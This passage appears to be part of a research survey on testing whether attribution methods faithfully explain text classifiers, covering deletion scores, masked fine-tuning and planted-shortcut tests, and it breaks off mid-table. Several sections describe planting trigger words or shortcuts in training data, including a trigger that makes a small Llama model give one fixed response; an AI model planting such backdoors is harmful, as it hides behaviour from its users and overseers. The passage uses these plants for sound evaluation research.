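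| IMDB | Yelp | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | SST | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.04 |

Relative to random word selection, DeepLift's explanations of the IMDB classifier are less faithful on SST than on IMDB, even though their raw score is higher. DeepLift's score rises from 0.25 on IMDB to 0.33 on SST, but the random score rises more, from 0.16 to 0.27. DeepLift's words are therefore 1.56 times as influential as random ones on IMDB and only 1.22 times as influential on SST.

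The result for the Yelp classifier is less clear. Its raw scores rise and its ratios fall, but the difference from random stays at 0.04 throughout. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend comparing with the random score but do not settle whether to divide or subtract, and here that choice decides whether faithfulness fell or stayed the same. Division is also biased against higher random scores, because comprehensiveness cannot exceed 1 in their version. The highest possible ratio is 6.25 when the random score is 0.16 and only 3.7 when it is 0.27. The reversal for the IMDB classifier appears with either method, since the difference shrinks as well.

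A random explanation's score provides a lower reference point but no upper one. Edin and colleagues showed that the highest possible score varies between models and texts, and they list this study among those whose findings may mislead. Even after dividing by the random score, part of the change between domains could come from differences in the highest possible score.

### Text from later years

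Text from the same source can change in language and subject over time. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on older texts and tested it on one set from the training period and two from successive later periods. For FactCheck, a collection of true stories and misinformation, the training texts ended in May 2019 and the last test set ran from May 2020 to July 2021.

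The study covered six datasets and eight attribution methods, adding LIME and two gradient-based variants of SHAP to the earlier five. Zhao and colleagues reported every score as a ratio to the random score, so a value below 1 is worse than random. These are their results for scaled attention, with the three test periods in order:

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | F1 | Comprehensiveness ratio |
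|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic of a news item | 89.1, 87.5, 85.5 | 2.95, 2.96, 3.08 |
| X-FACT | how accurate a statement is | 38.2, 37.4, 38.2 | 1.64, 1.74, 1.58 |
| FactCheck | truth or misinformation | 71.1, 70.6, 73.5 | 2.85, 0.99, 1.06 |
| Amazon digital music | sentiment | 69.3, 63.7, 58.2 | 2.71, 2.63, 2.52 |
| Amazon pantry | sentiment | 69.6, 68.2, 68.1 | 2.14, 2.13, 2.12 |
| Yelp | sentiment | 60.3, 59.2, 61.0 | 2.52, 2.30, 2.27 |

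Zhao and colleagues expected faithfulness to fall along with classification performance. That happened for digital music, but on AG News the classifier got worse and the explanations scored slightly better. On FactCheck the classifier performed about as well as before, while the score for scaled attention dropped to the level of random words. Zhao and colleagues call scaled attention the most robust of the eight methods, which fits the other five datasets. Scores for six of the other seven methods also fell on FactCheck, with plain attention going from 2.67 to 1.12 and DeepLift from 1.52 to 0.84. The seventh, LIME, stayed close to the random score in all three periods. A ratio alone doesn't show whether the attributions became worse or the classifier became more sensitive to random deletions.

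LIME had the best results in the original ERASER tests but scored below random on both measures for Yelp reviews from all three periods. A ranking of methods from one set of experiments may therefore not hold in another.

Zhao and colleagues also found a reason to doubt sufficiency, even for texts from the training period. They trained new classifiers on rationales alone and checked how often these gave the same label as the original classifier. On later Yelp reviews, the new classifier agreed with the original about 80 per cent of the time when trained on DeepLift's rationales and about 55 per cent when trained on those from input-times-gradient, yet DeepLift had the worse sufficiency. A likely explanation is that the new classifiers had learned to read fragments, whereas sufficiency is measured by giving fragments to a classifier that has only seen whole texts. The test isn't conclusive,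 because a new classifier may find clues in a rationale that the original never used.

### Damaged text as the cause

A review with its important words missing is an out-of-distribution input, even if the full review is ordinary. For example, in *Faithful to Whom?*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced words in a positive film review one at a time with an unknown-word placeholder, shown here as a box, starting with the words that integrated gradients had scored highest.

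| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The □ images and solemn words | 97.6% |
| The □ □ and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The □ □ and □ words | 71.7% |
| □ □ □ and □ words | 86.0% |
| □ □ □ □ □ words | 94.8% |

Masking three words lowers the probability by 27.4 percentage points, but masking five lowers it by only 4.3. The meaning of "words" doesn't justify 94.8 per cent certainty that a review is positive. The classifier has to return some probability for any input, and its training data included no inputs like this one.

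Crothers and colleagues tested whether such texts are unusual for the classifier by comparing its internal representations of masked and unmasked texts. The masked texts moved away from the centre of the original dataset in every case. With film-review phrases, which averaged 12 tokens, masking two important words moved a text far outside the region of ordinary ones. Longer texts changed less with each masked word, but the researchers had to mask many more words to change the label.

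The usual objection to deletion tests is that nobody can tell whether the probability fell because the classifier lost information or because the text had become strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument incomplete. They reply that, for one trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change, although a different classifier that was familiar with such texts might have reacted differently.

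Hase and colleagues object for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the training data, the output depends heavily on things that nobody intended the explanation to describe, such as the random initial weights. Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone placeholder, which never occurred in training. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the placeholder 0.50, "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.45. If another training run gives the placeholder 0.90, the score is 0.05, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "superb".

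The deletion score still correctly describes how the classifier behaves on the shortened text. This is useful to someone who will submit that text, such as a user editing a rejected comment. The score is much less useful as evidence of why the classifier labelled the full text as it did.

### Why scores cannot be compared between classifiers

If a model's reaction to damaged text varies between training runs, it will also vary between kinds of model. Crothers and colleagues compared BERT with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training procedure, on four datasets using a measure called fidelity. For each text, they masked words in order of importance until the predicted label changed and recorded the share of words masked. Fidelity is 1 minus the average share, so a high value means that masking a few words was enough to change the label. If the label never changes, the share counts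 as 1 and the text scores 0.

| Dataset | F1: BERT, RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT, RoBERTa | Label never changed: BERT, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review phrases (SST-2) | 0.910, 0.920 | 0.491, 0.455 | 35%, 36% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 0.903, 0.907 | 0.304, 0.118 | 9%, 86% |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 0.836, 0.830 | 0.103, 0.050 | 88%, 94% |
| Tweets about climate change | 0.650, 0.746 | 0.678, 0.722 | 6%, 14% |

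On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers perform almost equally well and use the same explanation method, yet BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. Earlier researchers had taken such a gap as a sign that RoBERTa is less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues point out that about 91 per cent of these comments are harmless, and that removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. Keeping the label "harmless" is therefore sensible, but it lowers a classifier's fidelity score.

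Crothers and colleagues also tested a claim that adversarial training, in which a model learns from texts altered to fool it, makes explanations more faithful. They trained 32 such classifiers and found no consistent effect. BERT's fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments texts rose from 0.103 to between 0.321 and 0.805, depending on the kind of attack in the training data. On film-review phrases, it stayed between 0.454 and 0.499, close to the original 0.491. They still consider these measures suitable for comparing explanation methods on a single classifier.

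Their objection adds to that of Edin and colleagues, which holds even when the text is undamaged. Their objection is also still relevant to current work. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how removing attention layers affects the faithfulness of explanations for language models. It computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the top 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, as ranked by LIME and SHAP. Removing layers changes the model, so a change in these scores could also reflect a change in how the model responds to missing words.

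### Fine-tuning on masked text

An early workaround was to delete the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and train a new classifier on what remained. The new classifier has been trained on texts with missing words, but it is not the one whose predictions needed explaining, and retraining it for every method and every amount of deletion takes a lot of computation. Hase and colleagues instead prepared the original classifier for deletions by adding to its training data a copy of every text with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

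*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) develops this idea into a three-step procedure. It relies on masked language models such as RoBERTa, which are trained to predict hidden words. Each hidden word is replaced by a placeholder called a mask token. However, the original training hides only about 12 to 15 per cent of the words, and fine-tuning on complete texts can undo what the model learned about the token.

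1. **Train with gaps.** In every batch of training texts, half stay complete. For each text in the other half, the developer draws a masking rate anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent and masks that share of its tokens at random.
2. **Check that masked texts are familiar.** The developer records the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts. A statistical test then compares these with its values on test texts in which an explanation has chosen the masked words.
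3. **Measure faithfulness.** The developer masks the most important 10 per cent of tokens, recomputes the explanation on the masked text, masks another 10 per cent, and continues until nothing is left. The explanation counts as faithful if performance falls further than it does with random masking, and a larger gap means greater faithfulness.

Recomputing the explanation in the third step accounts for redundancy. After "never dull" is deleted from a review, "never slow" may become the most important phrase, and a ranking made from the full text would not show this.

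Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on 16 datasets and found that it did not reduce performance on complete texts. They also masked every token, leaving only the text's length as a clue. A classifier should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, but those with masked fine-tuning did not.

The explanation methods scored very differently on the new measure, where zero means no better than random masking. Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records the effect. On film-review sentences it scored 51.6, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients, 12.2 for the simple gradient and −3.7 for one version of input-times-gradient. Leave-one-out has an advantage because it uses the same operation as the measure. That is legitimate if the explanation is supposed to describe the effect of masking, but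 its high score doesn't show that it is better in every other sense.

The costs are moderate for a new classifier and prohibitive for some existing ones:

- Training can need up to about twice as many passes through the data, although total training time did not increase in the experiments.
- Some runs failed to converge, at worst three out of five, with the larger RoBERTa model on artificial question-answering tasks.
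- Developers have to plan for masking before they deploy the classifier. If they fine-tune a deployed one again, they measure the new version and learn nothing certain about the old one.
- The procedure does not transfer directly to models that generate text one word after another, because these have no mask token.
- The statistical test can reveal that masked texts are unfamiliar but can never prove that they are familiar.

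Madsen and colleagues also could not show directly that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because that would require a valid score for the ordinary classifier, which their argument rules out. Random masking also does not make a new domain familiar. A classifier trained on masked film reviews has still not been trained on restaurant reviews, so its explanations for restaurant reviews still need to be compared with a random explanation.

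### Familiar deletions as part of the definition

In 2026 this precaution became a formal requirement. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define an attribution as faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: for every permitted change to the input, the change in output $\hat{\Delta}$ that the scores predict must be close to the real change $\Delta$,

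$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance set in advance. The second is validity: the model's training must have covered the altered inputs that the test uses.

In the review "What an amazing performance !!!", the Shapley scores for "amazing" and "!!!" each differed from the actual loss from a single deletion by 0.02, so they meet the first condition for single deletions if the tolerance is 0.03. If the classifier learned only from complete reviews, they fail the second condition, and the explanation is not faithful under this definition, however accurate its predictions are. Most of the deletion scores in the earlier studies would fail in the same way.

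Madsen, Ismail and colleagues credit the earlier work with meeting the validity condition through fine-tuning, and they extend the approach to the main training of a language model. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked, so it is used to missing words from the start. The model also routes much of its computation through a layer of labelled concepts. On average it performed within about 10 per cent of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This figure reflects the whole design, so it does not isolate the effect of masking.

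The validity condition is weaker than it sounds. Random masking can produce any pattern of gaps, but a model is trained on only a tiny fraction of them, and an explanation may pick a pattern that hardly ever occurs by chance. The statistical check from the fine-tuning procedure addresses this by testing the patterns that each explanation method produces.

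## Testing explanations against shortcuts planted in the data

Another way to test explanations is to plant a shortcut in a classifier's training data and check whether the explanations reveal it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed such a test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserting made-up words into some of the training texts and letting these words determine the label. If the trained classifier relies on them, a faithful attribution should give them the highest scores. Unlike with comprehensiveness or sufficiency, the evaluator knows part of the right answer in advance and doesn't have to delete anything to compute a score.

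### How the test works

Filippova and Ebert (2022), two members of the team, explain the method in a blog post with the same title. Their example uses the made-up words "zeroa" and "onea" in film reviews. When both words appear, the first one determines the label. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 (negative), despite its praise. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label of 1, because "zeroa" alone does not affect the label.

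The procedure has five main steps:

1. **Choose a shortcut.** The evaluator picks a rule that a classifier might plausibly learn, and words that never occur in the dataset.
2. **Plant it.** The evaluator copies randomly chosen texts, inserts the words at random positions and sets each label by the rule. These copies make the training set 20 per cent larger. The evaluator also builds a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
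3. **Train two classifiers.** One learns from the mixed data and the other from the original data.
4. **Confirm that the shortcut is in use.** On the shortcut test set, the classifier with mixed training should be right almost every time, and the other should do no better than chance.
5. **Rank the words.** The evaluator runs each attribution method on the classifier with mixed training and checks how high the planted words rank.

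In the experiments, the classifiers with mixed training scored at least 99.7 per cent in the fourth step and the others scored 50 per cent. Planting the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one word determines the label.
- **Token in context:** a word determines the label only if another particular word is also in the text.
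- **Ordered pair:** the order of two words determines the label, as with "zeroa" and "onea".

The last two imitate shortcuts that classifiers have learned from real data. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of the text, although "3" by itself doesn't indicate a bad review. For the two-word shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier had to learn the combination.

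They used SST-2 (about 20 tokens per text), IMDB (about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. On each they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. Their main measure is precision, the share of the $k$ planted words that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring words, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}.$$

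They also report how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted words. If a method ranks "zeroa" first and "onea" thirtieth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 30.

### Which methods found the planted words

The simple gradient gives a list of numbers for each token, which has to be reduced to a single score, for example by taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the average. The table shows precision on SST-2 for the three kinds of shortcut, in the order single token, token in context and ordered pair.

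| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.88, 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

For BERT, gradient length had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and its lowest precision was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDB. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the planted words when the shortcut had two. Input-times-gradient did much better on the LSTM than on BERT, but its precision fell from perfect on single tokens to 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB, so a developer who had tested it only with a single planted word would have trusted it too much.

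LIME was never the best method for BERT by a clear margin, but it was more consistent across the two models. With 3,000 samples, it matched or beat every version of integrated gradients in all nine BERT combinations.

Gradient length's advantage may come partly from its lack of a sign. The other methods in the table can give a word a negative score, as evidence against the predicted label, and Bastings and colleagues ranked words by their support for that label. In an ordered pair, one of these methods might score "onea" as evidence for the opposite class and rank it near the bottom. Gradient length ranks a word highly whichever way it pushes the output. This helps a developer looking for suspicious words but doesn't show which label they support.

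The result also conflicts with a deletion test by Madsen and colleagues, in which the simple gradient did much worse than integrated gradients on film-review sentences. However, they used a different classifier, and the score in a deletion test depends on how well all the words are ranked, whereas precision depends only on the top one or two.

### Small choices with large effects

Bastings and colleagues tried many versions of each method, and some minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. These examples are all for BERT:

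| Setting | Shortcut and dataset | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reduced by length or average | ordered pair, SST-2 | 1.00 or 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients with a mask-token, all-zero or padding baseline | single token, IMDB | 0.99, 0.59 or 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients of the raw output or the probability | single token, toxic comments | 0.70 or 0.28 |
| LIME with 100 or 1,000 samples | single token, toxic comments | 0.67 or 0.98 |
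| LIME hiding words with the unknown-word token or the mask token | token in context, SST-2 | 0.88 or 0.62 |

Averaging the components of a token's gradient lets positive and negative values cancel out. The gradient (3, −3), for example, has an average of 0 but a length of 4.2. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which averaged gradients, found single planted words in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

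The all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text did poorly here, giving almost the same results as input-times-gradient. Using 1,000 points on the line instead of 100 made little difference. LIME's results probably differed between placeholders because the classifier had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. Deletion scores have the same weakness, and methods that work by hiding words still have it when tested on a planted shortcut.

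### How much of the right answer is known

Sarpong and Commey value the test because, unlike human rationales, it provides a controlled standard for what the model relies on. But the standard covers only the planted words. The 50 per cent result in the fourth step shows that nothing else in the shortcut texts helps to predict their labels, but the classifier may still respond to other words, because it also has to label ordinary reviews by their wording. For example, in "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", "charming" may still raise the probability of a positive label without changing the outcome.

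Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by using test texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. This supports ranking the planted words highest. There is still no known correct answer for the order of the remaining words, the size of any score, or reviews without the shortcut.

A method could also score well because it favours unusual words, whether or not the classifier uses them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives some reason for concern, because in its tests the simple gradient and integrated gradients favoured different tokens and positions, even on artificial sequences of commas and full stops. Such preferences can come from the attribution method, the type of model or the random seed. Bastings and colleagues used a single training run for each result, so their figures don't show how much the seed matters.

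Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, reversed the test by adding a feature that correlates with the classifier's output, such as the word "peach" in a text, only after training. The classifier therefore could not have learned it as a shortcut. They report that LIME and SHAP can still assign importance to such features in text, tables and images. For text, a score above zero isn't always wrong, because a word can change a classifier's output even if it never occurred in training.

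### Shortcuts closer to real ones

A made-up word that always determines the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted actors' names in excerpts from IMDB reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and the names were in 0.3 per cent of the training texts. The classifier, based on the language model GPT-2, labelled 84 per cent of positive reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54 per cent after the researchers inserted the actor from the negative reviews. When the names were in 1 per cent of the training texts, it misclassified every review containing the actor associated with the wrong label.

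Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores that attribution methods gave to the bad actor's name and to random names in the same reviews. LIME and the researchers' own method both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their method adds up how much label information certain attention heads (separate attention units inside the network) take from each token. Disabling those heads reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, which is good evidence that they carry the shortcut. But with a 54 per cent success rate, the name didn't determine the prediction for every review, so a low score for it in a particular text isn't necessarily wrong.

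Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, planted a trigger word in a small version of Llama 3.2, a text-generating model, so that it would give one fixed response to any prompt containing the word. They then measured how much of each attribution fell on the trigger. In the version that responded most reliably, removing each word in turn scored a perfect 1.00, followed by sampled Shapley values (0.67), LIME (0.37), a regression-based version of SHAP (0.14) and integrated gradients (0.04). The order was the same in the less reliable version, but no method scored above 0.08. Removing words one at a time suits this task especially well because the response depends on a single word.

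These tests support the earlier finding that LIME is better than integrated gradients at finding planted words. Neither test used BERT or included the simple gradient, so they don't confirm that the simple gradient ranks first for BERT.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts that were already in the data. A language model proposes patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text has it, and statistical tests select the patterns associated with a label. Another model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was using the pattern.

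Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns in a dataset where, as in e-SNLI, the classifier must classify how two sentences are related. BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither classifier relied on this pattern. A classifier therefore may not have learned a pattern even if it is strong in the data.

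On SST-2 and IMDB, BERT used none of the 13 word patterns that the researchers could test. They see this as the expected result, because sentiment words are a valid reason for a sentiment label. However, the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the result shows only that BERT didn't need those words.

The planted-word test does not cover several of the patterns that BERT used, including the overlap in wording between the two sentences and the length of the second one. A word-by-word attribution cannot directly show either of these, or a news source's house style, which can be a shortcut in misinformation data. Filippova and Ebert say that evaluators should repeat the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or overlap, because results for single words may not hold for them.

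### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer checking a new classifier usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, unlike someone who planted it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation using only images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and trained some classifiers that relied on the planted signal and others that did not.

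They compared attributions using a measure of visual similarity, on which they count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, four attribution methods gave these results:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the tag, on images with the tag, against a map highlighting only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Classifier that doesn't use the tag, on the same images, against the same map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
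| The two classifiers' attributions on images without the tag | 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth |

The attributions highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also did so to a considerable extent for classifiers that ignored it. On images without the tag, they did not clearly reveal the shortcut. The weak similarity for three of the methods means that the two classifiers' attributions differed, but a developer normally has no shortcut-free classifier for comparison, and the difference doesn't identify a tag as the cause. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

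Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts, only those using a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a later study of unknown shortcuts, reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods.

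Adebayo and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply beyond images. A planted word resembles the hospital tag because a reader can see it once it is highlighted, while writing style is more like the blur. In text, as in images, an attribution can highlight a planted shortcut such as "zeroa" only when the input contains it. With software that flags words unrelated to the predicted class, nobody has to suspect a particular word, but the software still has to process a text containing it.

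## How results change between sentiment, hate speech and other tasks

An explanation method that ranks first on one classification task can rank near the bottom on another. Studies that change the task usually also change the text length, the classifier's training or the quality measure, so the difference in rank may not be due to the task.

### Five properties on three datasets

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared six explanation methods, three of them in two versions, on three datasets. They used BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short runs of words, and trained each five times. They scored every method on five properties:

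- **Agreement with human rationales:** how high the words that people marked rank in the attribution. This is plausibility.
- **Confidence indication:** how accurately a simple regression can predict the classifier's confidence from the attribution.
- **Faithfulness:** how quickly the classifier's performance falls as the researchers mask 10 per cent of the words, then 20 per cent and so on, starting with the highest-scoring ones.
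- **Rationale consistency:** whether two training runs of a model that process a text with similar internal activations also get similar attributions for it.
- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that cause similar activations in one model get similar attributions.

Atanasova and colleagues compare activations because two models can give the same label for different reasons, so matching predictions don't mean that the explanations should match.

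| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Tokens per text | Tokens marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | how two sentences are related | 27 | 5 (19%) |
| Film reviews | sentiment | 835 | 56 (7%) |
| Tweets | sentiment | 21 | 10 (49%) |

Averaged over all five properties, LIME ranked first of the nine versions for BERT on e-SNLI, fifth on film reviews and seventh on tweets. The choice of classifier mattered as much, since LIME ranked first on tweets for the CNN. These averages also combine strong and weak results. On e-SNLI, LIME ranked only fifth on faithfulness, and its lead came from other properties such as rationale consistency, where its correlation was 0.52. On tweets, that correlation was 0.11.

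The faithfulness scores for BERT show a clearer pattern. Each score is the area under the curve of performance against the share of words masked, so a lower score means a more faithful explanation.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Input-times-gradient, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Simple gradient, length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
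| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

The best methods did almost equally well on e-SNLI and tweets, which involve different tasks, but no method clearly beat random scores on film reviews. Tweets and film reviews are both sentiment data, so the kind of task cannot explain this result. Atanasova and colleagues suspect the length of the reviews, which is plausible because a reviewer can repeat the verdict many times in a long review, and masking 10 per cent of it removes about 83 tokens, compared with two in a tweet. But the film reviews also had by far the smallest training set (1,399 texts, against 21,983 tweets and 549,367 sentence pairs) and only 199 test texts. The gradient scores on them varied by about nine points between training runs.

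Summarizing the gradient by its average instead of its length worsened input-times-gradient's e-SNLI score from 37.1 to 57.0 (lower is better). Bastings and colleagues found a similar effect with planted words. Leave-one-out was barely better than random on the short texts, although it did best in Madsen and colleagues' tests on classifiers trained with masked words.

Agreement with people is even harder to compare between tasks, because the score depends on how many words they marked. Atanasova and colleagues measured it with mean average precision, which reaches 1 when all the marked words rank above all the others. Input-times-gradient scored 0.77 on tweets, 0.62 on e-SNLI and 0.19 on film reviews. Ranking words at random scored 0.57, 0.30 and 0.08, with tweets highest because half their words are marked. Dividing by the random score gives 1.4 for tweets, 2.1 for e-SNLI and 2.4 for reviews,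 which reverses the order. The method closed 47, 47 and 12 per cent of the gap between random and perfect scores, so the ranking of the three tasks depends on the calculation used.

### Sentiment, hate speech and grammar

Many studies of hate speech explanations use the *HateXplain* dataset (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and two or three marked the words that justified a hate speech or offensive label. They marked about 5.5 of 23 tokens per post on average. Classifiers that labelled the posts well did not score highly on plausibility or faithfulness.

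Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words from lists of hateful and offensive terms, so the dataset favours hate that a reader can recognise from single words. Three words, all names for ethnic or religious groups, appear in the rationales of 30 per cent of the hateful posts. This is a problem for plausibility scores because classifiers often learn the shortcut of treating any mention of a frequently attacked group as a sign of hate. On a hateful post, an attribution that reflects this shortcut highlights the group's name, and so do the annotators. The shortcut becomes visible only on harmless posts that mention the group, which have no human rationales.

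In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared explanations for BERT classifiers on HateXplain, the film-review sentences of SST-2, and CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Their method changes how LIME produces its altered texts. It hides some words and has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replace them, so that the classifier receives fluent text. Half of the 20 altered texts are meant to keep the predicted label and half to change it. The method then fits a linear model, as LIME does.

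The table gives AUROC and PR-AUC. AUROC is the probability that a random word that people marked scores higher than a random unmarked one, with 0.5 as chance. PR-AUC summarises the precision of the highlighted words as the method highlights more of them. Its chance level is the share of words that people marked.

| Method | SST-2: AUROC, PR-AUC | HateXplain: AUROC, PR-AUC | CoLA: AUROC, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
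| LIME-LLM | 0.681, 0.425 | 0.627, 0.485 | 0.598, 0.457 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665, 0.483 | 0.579, 0.491 | 0.540, 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.529, 0.455 | 0.521, 0.415 | 0.544, 0.393 |
| LLiMe | 0.439, 0.299 | 0.480, 0.312 | 0.391, 0.261 |
| LIME | 0.510, 0.366 | 0.336, 0.234 | 0.255, 0.210 |

Mihaila and colleagues call these results "explanation fidelity", but both measures compare the attribution with human rationales, so they measure plausibility. LIME-LLM may also have an advantage unrelated to BERT. It preferentially hides words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and its language model takes a label into account when choosing replacements. The associations that the language model has learned between words and sentiment or hate can therefore influence the scores.

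Ordinary LIME's AUROC of 0.255 on CoLA means that it consistently ranked the marked words below the others. Mihaila and colleagues argue that deleting words leaves nonsense that gives LIME no signal, but without a signal the AUROC should be about 0.5. Scores with the wrong sign would produce the lower figure. Reversing them would raise LIME to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, the best results on both datasets. This does not prove an error, but it makes LIME's low scores outside sentiment analysis weak evidence about how the tasks differ.

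The sample also had only 50 texts per task, all of which BERT had classified correctly. LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 was only 0.016. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, LIME-LLM's AUROC fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below integrated gradients on both.

LLiMe, a rival method that has a language model paraphrase the whole text, produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the HateXplain posts, compared with 4 per cent of the CoLA sentences and none of the SST-2 sentences. This is probably because the language model's safety filters blocked paraphrases of toxic posts. LLiMe's HateXplain score is therefore not very informative, because the method had valid explanations for only seven of the 50 posts. A moderation system that used LLiMe and withheld every label without an explanation would withhold most of its labels for hateful posts, for a reason unrelated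 to the classifier.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports a larger comparison on the same three tasks, with 436 test texts for SST-2, 752 for HateXplain and 161 for CoLA. Among the existing methods, one that combines attention with gradients agreed best with people on SST-2, while Grad-CAM, which weights the network's last layer by its gradients, did best on the other two. Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, is a small network that learns from human rationales to predict, from BERT's attention weights, which words people would mark. It agreed with people better than all the existing methods on every task. But because ExpNet was trained for this agreement, it could achieve it even where BERT relied on other words. Mihaila prefers plausibility as a standard because deletion tests have known flaws, but agreement with people still isn't evidence of faithfulness.

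### Hate speech in two languages

In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) penalised a classifier during training when its explanations differed from human rationales. They used HateXplain and BullySent, a set of about 6,400 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They report plausibility, measured as the F1 score between the highlighted words and those that people marked, separately from faithfulness, measured as comprehensiveness.

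| Method | English: plausibility | English: faithfulness | Hinglish: plausibility | Hinglish: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
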